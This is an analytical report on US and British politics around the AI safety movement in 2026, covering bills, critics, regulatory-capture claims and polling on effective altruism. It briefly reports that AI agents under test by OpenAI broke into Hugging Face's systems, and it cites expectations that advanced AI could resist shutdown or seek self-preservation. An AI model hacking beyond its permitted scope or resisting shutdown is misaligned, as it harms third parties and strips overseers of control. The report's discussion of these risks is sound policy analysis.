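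Republicans can sound more worried when they discuss the risks themselves. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, also reports that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI companies. Crane's question shows that at least some Republicans share the AI safety movement's central worry, but he did not propose a rule.

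### The administration and its opponents

The Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Instead, in June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with the companies that build the most advanced models, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains. In September, Axios reported that he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

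On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The AI safety movement also asks for outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted mandatory government review of powerful AI systems.

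House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, takes a similar position in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He says that AI companies should slow down if they want to and don't need the government to tell them, and he argues that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wants Congress to act immediately.

Some officials have attacked the AI safety movement, but Johnson's argument does not depend on distrusting it. Trump has also talked about the money to be made from AI. After the election, he said he fully supported "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and that only foolish leaders would turn down the wealth it could bring, according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*.

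Yet members of both parties have proposed binding rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone.

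Two other proposals would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worked together on the AI Kill Switch Act. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a similar bill, which the Senate blocked in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

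The more drastic proposals come from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Republicans who support mandatory audits or shutdown switches have generally not supported a pause, and most voters don't want to stop AI either.

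### After the November election

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new membership will change the balance of opinion in Congress even if no sitting member changes their mind.

Mathur found that about 60% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans are critical of AI, while about 15% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans are positive. At those rates, 37.5% of members in an evenly divided Congress would be critical and 42.5% positive. In a Congress with 315 Democrats and 217 Republicans, about 42% would be critical and 37% positive. The new members could differ from the old ones, and some are further from the industry than most Democrats. William Lawrence of Michigan, for example, called for a pause on AI development during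 his campaign.

Some evidence suggests that sitting members are shifting too. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders include Moran and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer. The caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in AI. It plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

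The parties may be finding it harder to cooperate on some details. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, has been rewriting it so that states could keep stricter laws and companies would have to disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. He and Trahan both want a binding law, so their disagreement is about its terms rather than whether to regulate.

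Candidates also raised concerns that were closer to voters' everyday worries than to the AI safety movement's warnings. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A legislator who won on those issues has no obvious mandate to license advanced models, although she may be open to the idea.

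### British MPs

In May 2023, YouGov surveyed British MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Like the American local officials that spring, most MPs evidently felt they knew too little about the subject.

Only 6% of the MPs surveyed thought that current regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), and Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in them. The government was then planning to leave AI regulation to those regulators. The survey had 108 respondents out of 650 MPs, so its margin of error is about nine points, far smaller than the gap between 69% and 6%. But an MP could express this lack of confidence because she wanted a powerful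 new agency or because she thought regulators would blunder if they tried to do more.

More recently, over 100 British lawmakers have backed a call for rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to California Insider. The call came from ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. One of the campaign's leaders is Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords (Fortune, 2026). The list of supporters shows that a movement group can win support from elected politicians, but not what share of Parliament agrees, because nobody collected the names of opponents. Ministers have been slower to act, and the title of a TIME article, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, sums up the result.

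### Do politicians know what their constituents want?

A politician who agrees with voters about AI, or is willing to follow them, may still oppose a rule because she wrongly thinks they oppose it. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American politicians are often badly wrong about public opinion. In 2012 and 2014, they asked state legislative politicians what share of people in their districts held particular views on issues such as gun control, abortion and same-sex marriage. They estimated the true shares by combining large national surveys with data on who lived in each district.

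Broockman and Skovron (2018) analyzed answers from 3,765 politicians on nine issues. Politicians from both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans made the largest errors. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators in those years, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

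Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported in 2019 that senior congressional aides also misjudged opinion in their constituencies, especially aides who relied more on business groups. In 2024, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found that most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also thought voters were more conservative than they were.

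Correcting legislators' mistaken beliefs about public opinion is difficult. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their own districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on AI. If the usual bias applies, politicians underestimate support for AI regulation, because most of them would regard more regulation as the liberal position. But the bias may not apply to an issue on which the parties' voters differ so little. After November's local votes against data centers, some politicians may overestimate how hostile voters are to AI in general.

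Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) describes a University of Maryland survey of 20,000 voters in 28 of the most competitive congressional districts, or about 700 voters per district. In Colorado's 8th district, majorities of both parties supported federal AI regulation. To test whether politicians underestimate such support, researchers could ask the representatives of those districts, and their opponents, to estimate local support for each proposal, then compare the estimates with the survey. If the estimates were far too low, some of the opposition to AI safety measures could be explained by a mistake about voters rather than distrust of the movement.

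## Who is hostile to the AI safety movement, and on what grounds?

Most of the AI safety movement's best-known academic critics want governments to hold AI companies to stricter rules, while the investors and Trump advisers who attack it want lighter rules or none. People in both groups accuse the movement of fearmongering and of helping the largest AI companies.

### Present harms

Many academics complain that the movement draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply. They dismissed the letter's talk of powerful digital minds as fearmongering. They wrote that the harms that mattered were already happening, as companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. They wanted laws that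 would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse both credit the technology with powers it lacks and help companies sell it.

One reply is that AI can be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Bender and Hanna could still answer that a company had been careless with a dangerous product and should be held responsible, which doesn't require theories about superintelligence.

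Some politicians shared the academics' complaint. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said he was concerned about existential dangers, but that AI was already selecting résumés. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, believed that most people who warned of existential threats were sincere, but wondered why so few of them also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

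Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the effective altruists, told Politico that Washington could deal with both kinds of risk at once. But he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which is close to what critics suspected the movement believed. Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the movement, gave a better answer. He said that working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research, and that people had called his foundation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID.

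The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in experiments with 10,800 American and British respondents, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but Lieu's complaint was about lobbying, and legislators who spend time on extinction have less time for issues such as facial recognition. Even so, present harms are still on Congress's agenda, and senior aides thought Congress was more likely to pass online protections for children than a federal AI framework.

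### Who decides what counts as safe

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made a milder criticism in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They took the dangers of AI seriously but objected to letting a small group of technical experts decide alone which risks count and whose values AI should follow. A model that reliably obeys its developer is not safe for people whose interests conflict with the developer's. Lazar and Nelson wanted social scientists and the people affected by AI to help define the problem.

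Mandatory testing would partly meet this objection, since elected legislators would write the law and courts could enforce it. But the legislators would still have to find auditors, and few people can evaluate advanced models.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Donald Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises him, makes a similar complaint from the right. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR was independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Unlike Lazar and Nelson, who would widen the narrow circle of experts, Sacks would do without the approval process that the experts are supposed to serve.

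The movement's reputation also affects safety researchers who don't belong to it. Roel Dobbe, who works on the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer wanted to call his field AI safety because "it's a tainted word now".

### The movement's ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, object to the ideas behind the movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Some of the others involve enhancing human beings with technology or settling space.

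Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Gebru's institute also works on more immediate problems, and TIME reports that it studies the poorly paid workers on whom the AI industry depends.

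The weakest part of the argument is its use of history. An idea with disreputable origins can still be true, and whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off does not depend on what a transhumanist believed in the 1950s. Many people also worry about AI without holding any of the seven ideologies. The history is more relevant to whether the movement's leaders can be trusted to decide what a good future looks like.

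The acronym also covers people who want opposite things. Torres told Politico that Silicon Valley thinkers had split between those who still expected an AI utopia and "doomers" who expected annihilation. A company racing to build AGI and a campaigner who wants to outlaw it can both come from this tradition, but they use the word "safety" for different purposes.

Gebru and Torres's recommendation is surprisingly close to that of MIRI, which belongs to the movement's most radical wing. They urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, rather than try to build a system that knows everything. This is sound engineering, because a tool for reading X-rays can be tested on X-rays, while nobody can list all the conditions in which to test a system meant to do anything. MIRI also wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. The two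 sides would disagree about almost everything else, including whether superintelligence is possible in the near future.

Other critics dislike the movement as a social group. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called effective altruism a cult in the Politico article, which also dwells on members' group houses and polyamory, which have no bearing on whether a model needs testing. Booker raised the lack of diversity among people in technology. The movement also showed seriously poor judgment about a donor when it took a great deal of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

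### Doubts about the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, mainly dispute the movement's forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and government offices may take decades to reorganise around it. They think this delay gives people time to notice and correct problems.

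Critics of the movement have also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from earlier fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but forecasters of AI extinction have no earlier cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt some of the remedies too. They warn that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by securing the software that attackers would target. But they support some rules, including requirements that companies be more transparent and report incidents.

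An unreliable estimate of a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. If nobody can say whether a risk is 0.1% or 10%, a government has good reason to require tests that would narrow the range. The attack on Hugging Face took place while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have prevented it. But stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped it, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that kind of measure.

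Many of the researchers Field surveyed had similar doubts. Of all respondents, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought people could always turn off AI systems that behaved badly. But 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the results are at least a year old. OpenAI has since claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, so researchers might now judge the distance to AGI differently.

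Researchers with Open Philanthropy funding suggested that language models could help people make biological weapons. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that anyone could find the same information with Google. Her objection was fair, since such a study needs a comparison group that uses only a search engine. But she was talking about the models of 2023, and the comparison has to be repeated as models improve.

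The economist Tyler Cowen asks why people who expect disaster don't bet on it by selling shares short. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns on AI risk, responded in an autumn 2026 episode, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Short selling is a poor test of belief in extinction, because the seller profits only if prices fall well before the disaster. Interest rates are a better test, because people who expected the world to end soon would save less and borrow more, which should push rates up.

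### The policy fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work inside the US government. The central facts are not in dispute, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises them for Fortune. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's work on AI rules, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow, in Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI, and Blumenthal had recently announced a plan to license AI developers.

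The arrangement was legal because, as Lazzaro explains, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of such fellows. Many of Politico's sources still considered it a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017.

Lazzaro wrote that the foundation was wielding its influence "covertly", but the funding is public. Open Philanthropy publishes a grant page for the fellowship's 2022 cohort that lists the total of $2,869,940, the fellows' names and their host organisations. However, a constituent who met one of these fellows in a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the fellow, and it is reasonable to object to that.

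Most of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he ran the programme independently, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, which included auditing AI tools for fairness and studying Russian biotechnology. He also said former employees of AI companies were sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics.

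The foundation, too, said it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. These answers address the suspicion that a donor was giving instructions, but a donor can also have influence by paying for one kind of expert and not another. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, made this point to Politico when he called the money for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

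Not all of Horizon's fellows seem to share the movement's main concern. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a post on a forum the movement uses, describes Horizon as a deliberate mixture of people who care about existential risk and people who want technology policy in general to go well. It calls both aims laudable but says some fellows work against efforts to reduce existential risk. This is one person's impression, and some readers told the author that their experience had been different. Still, the post is some evidence against the idea of a disciplined infiltration.

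The evidence of influence is stronger for the RAND Corporation, an old and respected think tank. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and that it played a crucial part in drafting Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so concern about existential risk had not displaced those subjects.

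The same article reports a dispute over whether the money changed research. Connell said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win future grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016, and that the foundation had not funded it to work on existential risks. Both statements could be true. Several other critics spoke only anonymously because they feared losing funding. Their anonymity makes their claims harder to check, but their fear suggests how much they thought the foundation's money mattered.

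Politico established that the movement had bought unusual access to policymakers, but not how much influence that access gave it. Neither article shows that a fellow changed the text of a bill.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the charge for conservative readers, and noted that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree on restricting chip exports to China.

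### Other journalists

Journalists suspicious of the movement disagree about regulation as much as academics and investors do. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

On the right, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) accuses Anthropic of a long campaign to spread fear and rig regulation in its own favour. The commentator Erick Erickson makes the same case in *The Resurgent Doomers*, where he calls effective altruism a cult and mocks its concern for shrimp welfare.

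Other journalists are sympathetic. Erickson was arguing against Kara Swisher, who on CNN had compared AI with the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert Wright, Shapira's guest, has written a book on AI and accused the industry's allies of smearing Bernie Sanders and Max Tegmark as stooges of China. Measuring how common either attitude is among journalists would require more than a few columns and broadcasts, such as a survey of reporters or a count of hostile and friendly articles in a representative sample of the press.

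### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can benefit from strict rules if the rules cost every company about the same amount. If a rule requires testing that costs each company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

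In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he was responding to a post by Jack Clark and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". He said the movement had traditionally sided with the left, resented its loss of influence, and was using California to impose laws on the whole country.

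Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because they profited from selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and executives who want protection from competitors are the bootleggers. He also called the believers a cult. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) named bad government policies as the greatest threat to technology start-ups.

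Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 counts against the charge that safety laws protect large companies from competition. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back this law, which makes leading developers disclose more about safety. If the law protected large companies, the others should have liked it too. Its strictest requirements also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so nearly every start-up is exempt from them.

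Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm owns part of Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the claims about its policies inaccurate. Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

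The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for some later proposals. In August 2026, Sacks attacked a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, supported it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval while China pulled ahead. A six-month queue would hurt a small developer with one product more than a company with several products already on sale. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting small developers or setting a deadline for the tests, which would weaken the argument about capture but not Sacks's argument about China.

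Anthropic has also pursued its own interests in ways that the movement dislikes. In October 2026, the safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, criticised the company for circulating a draft bill in Congress that was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The draft suggests that Anthropic wants light regulation, and the dispute shows that the company and the movement are distinct. MIRI wants to stop the work on which Anthropic's business depends, so regulatory capture can't explain MIRI's lobbying even if it explains Anthropic's.

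Critics who make the charge have commercial interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks invest in start-ups, which would have to pay for compliance. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (Spider's Web, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and its two founders had given more than $115 million in the 2026 election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials call the firm before acting on AI, and that a former official thought its chief lobbyist had a veto in practice. The White House denied this. Anyone who suspects Open Philanthropy because of its money and access has at least as much reason to suspect Andreessen Horowitz.

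### "If you can't control it, then don't do it"

Sacks also accuses the companies of hypocrisy. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI laboratories to slow development of their most advanced systems, and Sam Altman agreed. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks replied in a CBS News interview. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks wanted Amodei to either explain how he would make AI safe or let someone else run the company.

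In his post that weekend, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He said they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they already had good reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous lawsuits.

The standard answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and may not make the world safer. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes the investment analyst Gene Munster, who thought the companies would not slow down much because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but does better by continuing regardless of what the others do. Sacks thought a duopoly could solve the problem by itself. But Google announced a frontier model on September 30, so at least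 three companies would have had to coordinate.

Sacks's advice is also hard to follow. He told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between dominant competitors to hold back their products. In the same post, he mocked the idea that the companies needed an exemption from antitrust law.

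His reliance on lawsuits also has a limit. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm it could afford to pay for. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't reflect the full damage of an accident that would cost more than that. The movement worries most about accidents of that size.

### More rules or fewer

The critics' views of the movement are a poor guide to their views on regulation.

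| Critic | View of the movement | View of binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Rests on a discriminatory ideology and uses "safety" to avoid accountability | Want AI built for defined tasks with safety protocols; Gebru supports mandatory disclosure |
| Bender and Hanna | Spreads hype that helps companies sell AI | Bender supports mandatory disclosure and accountability |
| Lazar and Nelson | Leaves too much to a narrow group of experts | Want wider participation in governing AI |
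| Narayanan and Kapoor | Relies on unreliable forecasts | Support transparency and incident reporting; oppose limiting advanced AI to a few developers |
| Noah | Distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI as designers of the rules | Supports regulation |
| Sacks | Alarmist, and a vehicle for regulatory capture | Opposes approval before release; prefers product liability |
| Krishnan | A resentful lobby allied with the left | Warns against overregulation, especially by states |
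| Andreessen | Sincere cultists whom large companies exploit | Opposes most new restrictions |

In a survey, Gebru and Sacks would both say they distrust the AI safety movement, but they would disagree about whether AI companies need stricter laws. An academic's distrust of the movement is therefore not evidence that she opposes the rules most voters want. She may think the movement asks for too little, or for the wrong things.

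Critics who oppose new rules also tend to have more power than other critics. Sacks and Krishnan have worked in the White House, and Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council. Gebru and Bender influence the debate mainly through their writing. A count of hostile academics could therefore show widespread distrust but explain very little about why a bill failed.

Some people neither fully support nor fully oppose the movement. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations of AI but opposed limits that the leading laboratories would negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Someone with his view could vote for mandatory testing and against a coordinated slowdown, both of which the movement asks for.

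### Elites who support slower or supervised development

Influential people were openly divided by the autumn of 2026. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. A week before that call, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that the race to build AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, and some of his former colleagues publicly supported him. Employees of AI laboratories also published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Outside the companies, Sanders brought together Chinese and American computer scientists to warn about AI, and Hinton and Bengio had been giving warnings for three years.

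The best-known opponents of a slowdown included executives whose companies sell to AI developers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, publicly sided with Trump, who called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom said only that he still expected strong demand for computing, though press reports also counted him among the sceptics. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike thought a slowdown would come too late because dangerous models already existed. CrowdStrike's shares rose nearly 14% that day, while Broadcom's fell 4.8%.

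Opinion is divided even within single institutions. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes two people from the Foundation for American Innovation. Zach Graves, its executive director, said the Bay Area was very susceptible to cults, while Hammond credited the effective altruists with being well ahead on AI. In October, The Daily Beast reported a similar split in the White House over AI policy, between Sacks and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff.

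### Did the incidents of 2026 change anyone's mind?

Sacks softened his position slightly after the attack on Hugging Face, but only to support voluntary restraint. In May 2025, he had called loss of control over a superintelligence a legitimate worry that people were exaggerating far beyond the evidence. In September 2026, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that he supported their "decision to be responsible" if their unreleased models frightened them. He still told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

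Sacks remained opposed to mandatory approval. Four days after the November election, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and require it to review every frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as saying the result would be a "surveillance and censorship state". This objection differs from the one about regulatory capture, because a regulator controlled by the companies would be unlikely to censor them.

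Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, but in the autumn he backed out of giving another $25 million, The New York Times reported. He may have come to favour stricter rules, or he may have wanted to keep OpenAI out of an argument it was losing with the public.

Lieu's position has changed more clearly, although he had been skeptical of the movement rather than hostile to it. In late 2023, when an activist from the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open-source models, he made no commitment and said he wasn't sure that AI posed the threats she described. By 2026, he was co-sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

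## Does the public know and trust the AI safety movement?

Very few Americans know enough about the AI safety movement to trust or distrust it. In early 2025, at most about one adult in fifty could explain even roughly what effective altruism was, and no pollster appears to have asked the public to rate the movement's organisations by name. The evidence is better on AI scientists, whom Americans rate below other scientists, and on AI companies, which most people don't trust to regulate themselves.

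### Who has heard of effective altruism?

The most careful measurement comes from Pulse, a recurring survey by Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to the effective altruism movement. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2025) reports the answers of about 5,600 American adults who were asked between February and April 2025 which terms on a list they had heard of. Twelve percent marked effective altruism, but 8% marked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Many people evidently mark a term because its words look familiar.

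Elsey and Moss therefore asked anyone who ticked effective altruism and claimed at least a basic understanding of it to explain it in their own words. They judged the answers by a strict standard and a looser one. To meet the strict standard, people had to state a core idea clearly, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or mention a person or scandal connected with the movement. A vaguer answer could meet the looser standard, and definitions copied from the internet failed both. Between 1% and 2% of adults met the looser standard, and about 1% or fewer met the strict one.

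The test probably missed some people who had a vague impression of the movement but didn't type it out. But the true share is unlikely to be close to 12%, because so many people said they recognised a made-up term.

Most of the movement's other names were no better known. Only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than for the invented term, and 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom are famous among effective altruists, but only 1% to 2% claimed to have heard of them, about the same as for a made-up person, compared with 20% for Sam Bankman-Fried.

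Awareness of effective altruism was highest among people with high incomes and more education, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know what it was. People who had attended one of a group of highly ranked universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, were more likely to know than those who had attended other universities. Both trust and distrust of effective altruism are therefore concentrated among the well educated, mainly because they are more likely to know what it is.

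### What the few who know it think

Among people who passed the test, 65% to 70% viewed effective altruism positively and 20% to 28% negatively, depending on which version they had passed. If 1% to 2% of the 5,600 respondents passed, these percentages describe only 56 to 112 people, of whom between 11 and 31 had a negative view. Even for a simple random sample of 112, the margin of error would be more than nine points.

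The first wave of Pulse, in the summer of 2024, had found much less favorable views. Elsey and Moss's *Pulse 2024* (2024) reported that 51% of those who passed the strict test were positive and 38% were negative. Fewer than 1% of the 4,890 adults Rethink Priorities surveyed had passed, so the group had fewer than 49 members. A few people's answers could account for the apparent improvement, and Elsey and Moss found no reliable change.

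If 2% of adults knew what effective altruism was and 28% of those disliked it, informed critics made up at most about 0.6% of adults.

Some of the hostility may come from the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than those who had not. But Elsey cautioned that telling effective altruism's current admirers about FTX would not necessarily turn them against it, since some critics may have heard of it only through the scandal.

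Elsey and Moss also gave a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Among Republicans, 50% responded positively, compared with 67% of Democrats. The description was likely to appeal to people, because it said that effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of doing good and left out the movement's critics, donors and scandals. The responses show that most people don't instinctively object to how the movement describes itself. A description by a critic such as Timnit Gebru or David Sacks would presumably have produced a different result.

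### From effective altruism to AI safety

Effective altruism is an imperfect stand-in for the AI safety movement. The description mentioned AI only once, as an example of a long-term risk, after global poverty and factory farming. Someone could approve of malaria nets and still think that fear of AI is silly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are known for their work on AI rather than for effective altruism, and a person can admire their warnings without having heard of it.

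The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face, the resignations and the public calls for a slowdown in 2026, and more people have probably heard of the movement since. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published newer figures on effective altruism.

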